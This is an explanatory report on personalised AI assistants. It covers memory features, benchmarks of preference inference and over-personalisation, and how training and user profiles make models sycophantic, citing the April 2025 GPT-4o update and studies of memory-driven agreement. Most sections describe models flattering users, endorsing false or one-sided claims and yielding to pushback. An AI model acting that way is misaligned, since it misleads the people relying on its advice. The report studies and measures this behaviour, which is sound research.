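Claude saves short topics while the user is chatting and, on paid plans, can search old conversations. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* adds that Claude does not store health topics by default, so it might save the clerk's marathon but not her knee injury. This default is sensible for privacy, but if she later asks for a training plan, Claude could plan for the race without accounting for the injury, unless it searches the old chat or she mentions her knee again. The first time Claude declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice that lets the user change the setting.

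Google's Gemini relies more on connected accounts. Its Personal Intelligence feature draws on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that a user's emails and photos often exceed the million tokens (pieces of words) Gemini 3 can read at once by orders of magnitude. Gemini therefore searches for relevant items and condenses them, which Google calls "context packing". Users have to switch on the connections to their apps, but according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, learning from past chats is on by default.

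None of these companies describes training a separate model for each user, which is what Branwen proposes for guardian angels. They use some conversations to improve the models that everyone shares. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, gives the example of a number plate that Gemini found in a family photo. Google trains Gemini to look up a number plate when someone asks for it, but does not train it on the photo.

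### How accurately models infer preferences

Storing what a user says is easier than working out what they want. The most recent test of working out what users want is *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for which 42 people logged their daily lives for 28 to 44 days, including food, work, exercise and shopping. Each person also answered 100 four-option multiple-choice questions about their preferences. A model reads each person's log and predicts their answers. Its score is the share it gets right, averaged over the participants, and declining to answer counts as zero. Random guessing would score about 25%.

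Zhang and colleagues tested 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The best score was 55.0% when models received only the full log, and 73.2% when they also received a profile of the person and a deliberately vague summary drawn from the person's survey answers. No real assistant would have that summary, so 55% is the more realistic figure.

Even that figure may be too high, because about half the events in each log are synthetic, and the researchers wrote some of them to express the person's preferences through behaviour. Removing these clues lowered scores by 3 to 6 points in the condition with the most information. A perfect score is probably impossible, though, because people are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. The reasoning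 of the off-switch game still implies that an assistant that is wrong about nearly half of a person's preferences should usually ask before acting on one.

The PersonaMem benchmarks test how a model uses what it infers about a user. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) includes over 1,000 personas who reveal their preferences indirectly, through ordinary requests. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from more than a million records of real social media activity, such as likes and skipped posts. The researchers pooled and resampled these records to create 200 artificial users, then gave them chats, calendars and messages. Each user's history is about 400,000 tokens long.

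A language model grades most of the written answers on whether they use the relevant preferences, and in the right amount. Some errors count as failures, such as exposing private information or relying on an expired preference. For recommendations, the model being tested ranks 16 posts, one of which the user went on to engage with. If that post is ranked r, the standard formula gives a score of 1 / log₂(r + 1) when r is 5 or less, and zero otherwise. First place scores 1 and second place about 0.63.

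Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall score, 53.7%, working as an agent that searched the user's files. GPT-5.5 scored 53.4% by reading the whole history. Both models are older than the best ones in Zhang and colleagues' test. Scores varied widely by task.

| Task | Range across eight set-ups |
|---|---|
| Answering without inventing a personal fact | 47.0–89.0% |
| Keeping up with changed preferences | 56.9–79.7% |
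| Serving a motive the user has not stated | 41.9–65.5% |
| Warning of a likely mistake only when there is one | 8.3–12.5% |

In the last task, for example, a user asks about trains to Newark airport when their calendar shows a flight from JFK. A person who depended on an assistant would very much want it to detect such conflicts, but no set-up did so reliably.

The form of the memory also matters, because a summary can track what a user currently likes but lose specific things they said. When GPT-5.5 used a running summary instead of the full history, its score on changed preferences rose from 73.1% to 79.7%, and it read about 5,000 tokens per question instead of 417,000. But its score for finding a post the user only vaguely remembered fell from 48.8% to 6.2%.

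Both benchmarks mostly measure tastes and habits. The task about unstated motives is probably the closest to the clerk's career, and even the best set-up scored only about two thirds on it. It remains largely untested whether an assistant could tell if she wants to teach or only likes to think about it.

### Whether the context helps

Context about the user can improve an answer. OpenAI gives the example of a diver who asks what to buy for automatic flash with their underwater camera. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the diver to check what is compatible. With memory, it names a trigger that fits the camera and housing they own. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, recall of facts in OpenAI's own tests rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3%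 to 71.3%. These figures compare OpenAI's newer memory with its older one, so they don't show how much memory improves advice overall.

Context can also matter for safety, since the same training plan may be fine for one runner and bad for another. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found a gap between safety ratings made with and without considering the user's circumstances. An assistant that knows about the clerk's knee has a chance to give her safer advice.

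A model can have the relevant facts about a user and still give unsuitable advice. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) gave models a profile of the user and scored whether their answers were safe for that person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest safety score, 32.2, compared with 68.5 for helpfulness. GPT-4o scored 20.5 for safety and 82.1 for helpfulness. Current models are much more capable, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest. Personal context can also make answers less safe by leading a model to treat a harmful request as legitimate, a problem that *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) examines.

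The most direct evidence on whether memory makes answers more useful comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, one with nine of the participant's stored memories and one without. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of cases and the answer without it in 41.9%. In the rest, they rated the two answers about the same.

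The results differed widely between models. With Claude Opus 5, people preferred the answer with memory by 48.1% to 36.5%, and with GPT-5.2 by 44.1% to 34.9%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, they preferred the answer without memory by 59.5% to 30.7%. The results also depended on the prompt. When it told models to use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, people slightly preferred answers with memory, by 43.3% to 40.6%. When it told models to bring in personal context wherever possible, people preferred answers without memory by 49.3% to 34.6%.

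The researchers selected pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, so the results don't describe everyday questions, many of which memory may hardly affect. Participants also judged single answers, whereas much of the benefit of memory may be that people don't have to repeat themselves over months of use. Still, the study gives little support to the idea that more personal information reliably improves answers. Automated judges also chose the answers with memory substantially more often than the users did, which is a reason for some caution about benchmarks that use a language model to grade personalisation, including Jiang and colleagues'.

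### Wrong, outdated and misplaced facts

Google has been fairly open about how Gemini can draw wrong conclusions from accurate records. Woodward notes that hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that a father loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son. Venkatachary describes a receipt for heavy metal tickets that were a present for the user's brother, and a confirmation email for a book that the user returned the next day.

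Other conclusions were once right but have become outdated. Gemini may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. Even an explicit correction may not last. For example, a user who says they don't usually eat steak may get another steakhouse recommendation a week later.

An assistant can also misapply a fact that is true and current. In another of Venkatachary's examples, a user with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy, and Gemini assumes they want only running socks, though they may need socks for the office. *Memadapter* (2026) describes a benchmark built on the distinction between memories that are merely related to a question and memories that are valid evidence for the answer.

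In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency, which they call over-personalisation. They took long conversations involving 20 speakers from an existing dataset, treated one side as the user and the other as the assistant, and generated 1,700 test questions, which human reviewers checked. Some questions are unrelated to the user's interests, and others only seem related. A second group tests whether the assistant keeps giving similar answers to different questions. The score for this is 1 − s̄, where s̄ is the average cosine similarity between the answers. The rest test excessive agreement, including whether the assistant accepts false memories, which are events the user mentions that are not in its records.

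Six models were tested without memory and with four memory systems. Adding memory lowered the average score, where higher is better, by between 26.2% and 61.1%. The results for GPT-4o-mini illustrate this drop. The simplest system searches past conversations, while the open-source MemU also summarises them.

| Test | No memory | Simple search | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 99.9 | 77.6 | 38.0 |
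| Questions that only seem related | 99.6 | 59.0 | 37.4 |
| Variety across answers | 71.9 | 63.3 | 54.0 |
| Rejecting false memories | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.3 |
| Average, including other tests of agreement | 83.1 | 56.0 | 40.5 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to assistants with memory. An assistant that knows nothing about the clerk can't bring up her marathon when asked about web browsers, so its near-perfect score on unrelated questions is automatic. The models are also old by now. In Jiang and colleagues' later test, newer models scored between 74.9% and 87.3% at leaving personal details out of general questions. They were less consistent when the user's history included a sensitive event, such as a divorce, scoring between 38.0% and 77.3%.

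The results on false memories are harder to dismiss. Suppose the clerk asks how last spring's knee operation should affect her training, though she never had one. Memory made every model in the main results table more likely to go along with this kind of error, even though a record of her past should help an assistant question it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26.4 without memory, and between 14.0 and 17.1 with it. If the system then extracts notes from that conversation, it could save the operation as a fact and use it again.

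Hu and colleagues traced part of the problem to search, because the memory systems returned notes even when none were relevant. The models then gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Better search would not be enough, because the notes returned for the misleading questions did resemble what the user had asked.

With GPT-4o-mini, the memory system MEMOS had the best recall but did not show the most restraint. It scored 77.9 on a separate recall test, against 48.7 for simple search, but only 41.9 on avoiding over-personalisation, against 56.0. Hu and colleagues also tried reminding models to check whether a memory was relevant, and condensing the memories first. The most effective methods improved restraint by up to 20% but often reduced recall, by as much as 8.5%. Methods that preserved recall improved restraint by at most 6.7%.

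An assistant that never used what it knows about a user would avoid over-personalisation, but it would also give the clerk a training plan that ignored her knee. *MemCalib* (2026) therefore measures both over-use and under-use of this knowledge, in health questions, general help and coding. Reducing both seems a better target for designers than reducing over-use alone, since either can harm a user.

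### Viewing, editing and deleting memories

The obvious remedy is to let people see and correct what the assistant has stored. All three companies offer some way to do this. Claude lists what it remembers by topic, and the user can read, edit or delete each topic. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* points out that correcting one short file fixes every later conversation. ChatGPT shows a summary that the user can correct. It may also list an answer's sources beneath it, such as an old chat or email.

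This works well for a simple error. If the clerk finds "runner with a bad knee" in the list, she can change it in a few seconds. Removing a fact completely takes more effort because it may be stored in several places. Deleting a chat with Claude does not delete the memories that came from it. In ChatGPT, the option "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant refer to something less often but does not delete the source. To remove a saved memory fully, OpenAI tells users to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any other copies, including those in archived chats, files and connected apps. Gemini users must delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app. Google warns that if they instead delete an email or photo from a connected app, Gemini's answers may not change until days later.

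The larger difficulty is the number of entries a user would have to check. The participants in Zhang and colleagues' study had about 440 logged events each, real and synthetic, after roughly a month. Few people would read through several years of such entries to find the outdated ones. A summary is easier to check, but it leaves things out. OpenAI says its summary does not include everything ChatGPT remembers, and that the sources shown under an answer may not include everything that shaped it.

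Some errors also can't be fixed by deleting an entry. The father's golf photos are all accurate, and he probably wants to keep them, but Gemini wrongly infers from them that he likes golf. It may make the same inference each time he asks for weekend plans. He can tell it that he doesn't like golf, but only after a bad suggestion has revealed the mistake. The clerk may find a mistake harder to notice, because advice to resign might look good to her even if it rested on a misreading of her complaints.

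## Why assistants agree too much, and what knowing the user adds

An assistant could interpret the payroll clerk's complaints correctly and still advise her badly by telling her what she hopes to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the assistant should correct, qualify or resist what the user says. If she writes that she will hand in her notice on Friday and asks whether she should, a sycophantic assistant will say yes, even if its notes about her rent suggest otherwise.

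Assistants agree too much partly because of how companies train them. Giving an assistant a profile of the user seems to make the problem worse, though studies differ widely on how much.

### How training can reward agreement

A company trains a base model to predict text, then trains it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scores well. The scores often come from a reward model trained on comparisons, in which a person or another language model picks the better of two answers to the same message. The reward model learns to give higher scores to answers like the chosen ones.

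Suppose a runner writes that sore knees are always caused by the wrong shoes, and raters compare two answers. One corrects him, and the other agrees and recommends a new pair. Most raters may choose the correction, but some will share the runner's belief, and others will like the friendlier answer. The reward model is trained only on which answer raters chose. If they choose agreement often enough, the model will reward it along with accuracy and clarity.

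Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealised version of the training, the probability that the finished model gives answer *y* to message *x* is

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_base(*y* | *x*) · exp(β · *r*(*x*, *y*)).

Here π_base is the model before this stage, *r* is the learned reward, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. When β is small, agreement with false claims increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. When β is large, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can also cause this increase.

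In an invented example, a base model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A standard reward model turns those odds into a reward difference of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn a single lower reward, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. The model then agrees 27% of the time when β is 1, 46% when β is 3 and about 65% when β is 5.

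A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. The result also depends on how often the base model already agrees. One that agreed only 1% of the time would reach about 7% at the highest of these settings. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect almost disappears when the base model is confident of its answer whatever the user believes, so questions about jobs and marriages are probably more vulnerable to it than arithmetic.

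Researchers suspected that human approval made assistants agree too much well before anyone had described this mechanism. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

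Sharma and colleagues then examined 15,000 pairs of answers from data Anthropic had collected for training. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6%. People also tended to prefer truthful answers. When the researchers optimised answers more strongly against the reward model used for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Even this early evidence suggested that human approval was only one of several causes of sycophancy.

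### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

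OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The automated evaluations generally looked good, the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, and none of the release checks specifically tested for sycophancy. The users' approval was weak evidence, because people can be expected to like a model that agrees with them too much. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

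OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, added that a single default personality could not suit all 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. That is a reasonable argument for personalisation, but an assistant adapted to one person can flatter that person just as easily. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but in May 2025 it had no evidence of a broad effect. Researchers have since found some evidence of one.

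### Telling warranted agreement from flattery

An answer that agrees with the user may win a comparison simply because the user was right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate such cases from flattery. They did the work at Meta, which wants to sell people personal agents, so it is to their credit that their largest effect is inconvenient for the company.

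Their grader, a language model, first labels each claim the user makes, for example as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or impossible to verify. It then rates the assistant's response on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader reports inappropriate agreement only when a claim needed correction and the response did not challenge it enough. An assistant can fail without saying that the user is right, for instance by drawing up a plan that assumes a false premise.

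The clerk's message about resigning might contain several kinds of claim. If she writes that her manager shouted at her today, the assistant can't check this but has no reason to doubt it, and sympathy is appropriate. Her claim that he will never change is a prediction with little evidence to support it. If she adds that she can manage without a wage until she qualifies as a teacher, her profile may show that she can't. A good assistant can be kind about the shouting and still question the other two claims.

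The grader's judgments matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test answers. In all 24 mismatches, the grader found inappropriate agreement and the majority did not. The grader's rates of inappropriate agreement are therefore probably somewhat high, but comparisons between conditions should be less affected.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the grader on three collections of human comparisons. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had studied, in which paid workers chose the more helpful answer. Chatbot Arena contains votes from people comparing models on an open website. Community Alignment contains choices from people in five countries and is meant to capture diverse values.

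| | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

People preferred agreement only slightly, and often where it was warranted. For valid factual claims, the gap in favor of agreement was above 14% in both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and 4.1% in Community Alignment. The collections differed most on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a one-sided account of a quarrel. For these claims, the gap was 23.4% in Chatbot Arena, 3.4% in HH-RLHF and −2.3% in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

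Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that people generally like flattery and so teach it to models. That seems right, but a weak preference can still do harm. Excluding ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the invented example above. The researchers also suggest that a reward model trained on many cases of warranted agreement could learn to favor agreement in general. They did not train a model on these comparisons, so they could not measure how much of the preference it would learn.

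### Automated judges and earlier stages of training

Companies can also have a language model score answers against written criteria, called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Although their request did not mention sycophancy, the rubric for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

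For each value, the researchers trained two copies of a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, one with a rubric that rewarded the value and one with a rubric that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained towards the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, and the copies trained towards the opposites did so in 36.9%, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference was 0.34 points after ten steps and was still growing at the end of training. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at almost 6 points.

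The researchers picked these values because judges applying them seemed likely to favour sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the effects went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant instruction to be supportive can train a model to agree too much, but it doesn't measure how often companies make this mistake.

Some of the tendency comes from training that takes place before a model is trained as an assistant. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from five families, including base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, and versions that had. Each version answered multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model moved towards the suggested answer, and moved further when the suggestion came from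 a professor than from someone unreliable.

When the user objected to an answer, the base models mostly kept it, but every version trained as an assistant dropped correct answers more often than its base model did. If the objection named another option, most of the trained versions gave up confident answers nearly as often as uncertain ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that models learn to give weight to a claim in the prompt during the original text training, and to give in to objections during the later stages.

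Their models were small, but the distinction is useful for thinking about personalisation. A user profile reaches the model in the prompt, before it answers. If the profile lists someone's profession and firm opinions, those details may add weight to their claims, much as the mention of a professor did. Changing how companies collect human preferences might then do little to reduce this effect.

### What a profile adds

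The most controlled evidence on profiles also comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues. They used 953 artificial personas from PersonaMem-v2 to generate 3,298 messages, each designed to get an assistant to agree with one persona's mistaken or doubtful claim. Fourteen models answered the same messages with different accompanying material.

| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
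|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the persona | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same persona | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about science and coding | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with a persona, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A different persona's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation about science and coding, without a profile | −1.45 |

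The first row is closest to an assistant that loads a user's profile at the start of a new chat. Another person's profile made little difference, so the effect seems to depend on the profile fitting the message, not just on the extra text. All fourteen models agreed more when given the matching profile, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

Without a profile of the user, assistants were more likely to agree inappropriately when a message signalled little openness to disagreement (34.2% on average) than when it invited disagreement (14.0%).

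A profile need not have this effect, because the same facts can support a good answer. Suppose the clerk's profile records a year of quarrels with her manager, savings worth four months' rent, and a one-year teaching course she once nearly took. She writes that she will resign on Friday to retrain, and asks the assistant to confirm this is right.

| In her profile | In a flattering answer | In a good answer |
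|---|---|---|
| A year of quarrels | Proof that she has been patient for long enough | A real reason to leave, from notes she mostly wrote on bad evenings |
| The course she nearly took | A sign that she was always meant to teach | A question about what stopped her last time |
| Four months' savings | Left out | A shortfall of about eight months' rent, unless she finds funding or part-time work |

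Both answers are personal and can be warm, but the flattering one may feel more personal because it turns the facts into a story about who she is. The good answer might still support her plan, for example by suggesting that she secure a place and funding before giving notice. It should change if she had two years' savings, but if only her mood changed, its account of the money should stay the same.

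Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They took questions that a model could answer without knowing anything about the user, and switched the preference recorded in the user's profile from one option to the other. The answer moved to the opposite side in 94.8% of cases. Some movement would be sensible for a choice of career, since whether the clerk wants to teach is part of the question, but it is much harder to defend on a question of fact.

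### Profiles drawn from real conversations

Because artificial personas express their views more plainly than most people do, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected real conversations for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American students sent their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, about 90 questions each on average. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full conversation history or a memory profile distilled from it.

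The models responded to ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum's users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Jain and colleagues counted a response as sycophantic only if it did not hint that the person was in the wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with full history, in points | Change with memory profile, in points |
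|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from, possibly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. That instruction may have partly worked as an instruction to please the user. GPT 5.1's result suggests that a profile need not increase agreement, but even without one, the model sided with the user in 41% of cases.

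Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. Unrelated, machine-written conversations raised agreement by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead found a small decrease after long conversations about science and coding, so the effect of context alone probably depends on the model and the material.

Knowing the user had a clearer effect in a second task, in which two models explained political topics and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own views. A conversation history alone made no significant difference. When the model had correctly inferred a student's politics, its explanations moved towards them by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A better understanding of the user, which advocates of personal AI count as progress, made this mirroring possible.

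### How memory can keep the mistake and lose the correction

Memory can also cause trouble because of what it stores. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MIST, in which a simulated user expresses a misconception in one conversation and the model later answers a question on the same subject. The questions cover science, medicine and everyday moral choices. A model counts as sycophantic if it answers correctly without any history but switches to the answer the misconception favours when given the history.

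GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions when it had the full earlier conversation. When it instead had notes extracted by a commercial memory system, the rate rose to 18.1% with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was far smaller on science and medicine questions, where GPT-5.2 stayed below 4% with all three systems.

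Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the step that extracts the notes, which often keeps what the user said and drops the assistant's reply. If the clerk once wrote that a loyal employee should never look for work elsewhere, and the assistant gave her good reasons to doubt it, the note may record only her belief. Months later, the model reads it as a settled fact about her.

The tests support this explanation. Sycophancy with Mem0 was 42.1% when the assistant in the earlier conversation challenged the misconception, hardly different from the 43.7% when it supported it. When the user then admitted the mistake, sycophancy fell to 6.9%, since the correction now appeared in the user's own words. Accurate beliefs also had a strong effect. On moral questions that a model had first got wrong, a correct belief in memory led it to the right answer in 72–87% of cases. The models seem to rely heavily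 on stored beliefs, whether or not they are true.

### Why the sizes differ

The published effects range from nothing to more than 40 percentage points, partly because the studies measure different things.

| Study | What the model received | What counted as sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | A paragraph about an artificial persona | Not challenging a claim that needed it |
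| Jain and colleagues | A profile distilled from a student's real chats | No hint that a user in the wrong had done anything wrong |
| Bensal and colleagues | Notes that often contained the misconception itself | Switching from the right answer to the one the user's belief favoured |
| Wang and colleagues | A detailed profile, retrieved conversations, or both | Moving from a general answer towards the user's preferences |

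Wang and colleagues use the broadest measure, because it compares a personalised answer with a general one and counts movement towards the user. On a scale where 100 means no such movement, the average score of the 13 models they tested fell from about 87 without personal information to about 31 with a profile, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 76.2 to 10.3. The researchers acknowledge that some of that movement could be useful adaptation, so these scores are a poor guide to how often a profile leads to bad advice.

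Study design also affects the results. Jain and colleagues used only ten scenarios, the user was at fault in every one, and each response was limited to 75 words, which leaves little room for a mixed verdict. Bhattacharjee and colleagues averaged over thousands of messages and 14 very different models. Without a profile, those models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from under 1% to almost 48%, and the average rise is much smaller than the rise in some models. Bensal and colleagues put the tempting belief directly into memory, and their moral questions offered only two answers, so any model that changed its answer changed it to the wrong one.

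The increase of about 7 points is probably the most useful starting figure for an ordinary question to an assistant that loads a short profile. It may be too high, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect real users to give weaker and more scattered signals than their personas did. The larger figures are more useful as warnings about particular situations, such as when a user asks the assistant to judge a quarrel or returns to a subject on which its memory has stored a mistaken belief. A model can also do well on one test of sycophancy and badly on another, so a buyer can't judge a model's sycophancy from a single score.

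### How often it happens in real requests for guidance

These experiments show how models respond to pressure, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives an estimate for one product, Claude. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these, 26% were about careers and 12% about relationships.

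An automated grader found sycophancy in roughly 3,400 of the guidance conversations in the sample, or 9%. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. One of Anthropic's examples is agreeing that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call", which is close to what the clerk wants to hear. In relationship questions, Claude often agreed that the other person was at fault after hearing only one side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

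Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% on other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that models trained as assistants tend to give in to objections. However, people may also push back more on the subjects where Claude is weakest anyway.

The grader was another Claude model and may have misjudged some conversations. The figure for spirituality is especially hard to interpret because graders have no agreed facts for checking most religious beliefs. Anthropic also did not report whether users with memory switched on received more sycophantic answers, the finding most relevant to concerns about personalisation.

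### What reduces it

Anthropic used its findings to train newer models. It identified how people push back, wrote artificial relationship problems based on those patterns, and had Claude produce two answers to each. A second copy of Claude graded the answers against Anthropic's written principles. Claude Opus 4.7 was then about half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and it improved on other subjects too.

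The test was demanding in that the new models had to continue real conversations in which an earlier Claude had already been sycophantic. It may also have made the older models look worse, since Anthropic chose conversations in which earlier versions had failed. Anthropic cautions that much else changes between models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from this training. The method also depends on an automated judge, and the experiment with rubrics suggests that the judge needs written principles that make clear when an assistant should correct users rather than support them.

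Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user. The penalty is just large enough to keep agreement with false claims from rising during training, and the method otherwise changes the model as little as possible. In the earlier example, the penalty would be 0.41, and the model would still agree 20% of the time. This would prevent the increase but leave the deference that Yao and colleagues found in base models. A larger penalty could also remove some of that deference, but it might make the assistant argue with people who are right.

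Other remedies change what happens when a user asks a question. Wang and colleagues had models first consider whether they needed the user's profile and memories. This nearly eliminated irrelevant personal remarks in some models but did less for sycophancy, since a model can stop mentioning a user's preferences and still lean towards them. GPT-5.4-mini's sycophancy score improved from 20.3 to 48.0, compared with 99.5 when it had no personal information.

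Changing the memory worked better in the tests by Bensal and colleagues. They tried three changes to Mem0 and checked that it could still recall facts from long conversations.

| Version of memory | Sycophancy on moral questions | Accuracy of recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| A warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Notes that also draw on the assistant's replies | 20.3% | 75.2% |
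| A summary of the conversation in place of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summary preserved who had said what and was no less accurate for recall, but the researchers built no way to update it when the user changes their mind. When the notes included the assistant's replies, the system often recorded the assistant's corrections as the user's beliefs, alongside the original mistakes. A memory that kept the two apart would be better, but the researchers have not yet tested one.

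None of these studies covers models released in autumn 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so current rates may be quite different. Jain and colleagues suggest that an assistant could detect sycophancy by comparing its answer with one written without any context. Users can run a rough version of this check by asking a question again with memory switched off. If the assistant tells the clerk to resign only when memory is on, she should ask which fact about her made the difference. The answer without memory isn't necessarily better, because it can't take into account that her savings would last only four months.

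## How human-likeness and flattery raise trust

If the assistant agrees that the payroll clerk should resign, she may trust it more and feel surer of her plan. People judge a chatbot partly by whether its answers turn out to be right, but that can take months to find out. In the meantime, she can judge it by its manner, such as how kindly it writes, whether it remembers her manager's name and whether it takes her side.

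Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits such as feelings, intentions or understanding to a machine. Recent experiments suggest that human-likeness has weaker and less consistent effects on trust than flattery does, although many researchers had expected anthropomorphism to be the main way a chatbot's manner leads people to trust it more than they should.

### Why people respond socially to machines

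In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room.

Research in the 1990s by Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and others helped to explain such reactions. Their theory, "computers are social actors", holds that people respond socially to a machine without believing it is human. As Kirk and colleagues summarise it, the machine has to give social cues, such as a greeting or a joke, and seem like the source of a message, not just a channel for one. A chatbot easily meets both conditions, but a phone fails the second because it mostly carries messages from other people. A recommendation algorithm may know a lot about someone's tastes, but few people feel close to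 one.

Nass and colleagues also found that people preferred computers that matched their personality, grew more like them over time, and praised them. Although those computers were primitive, a personalised assistant that agrees too much behaves in much the same way. But according to the "uncanny valley" hypothesis, people like a robot more as it becomes more humanlike, until it is hard to tell from a human and starts to unsettle them.

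### The cues people notice in a chatbot

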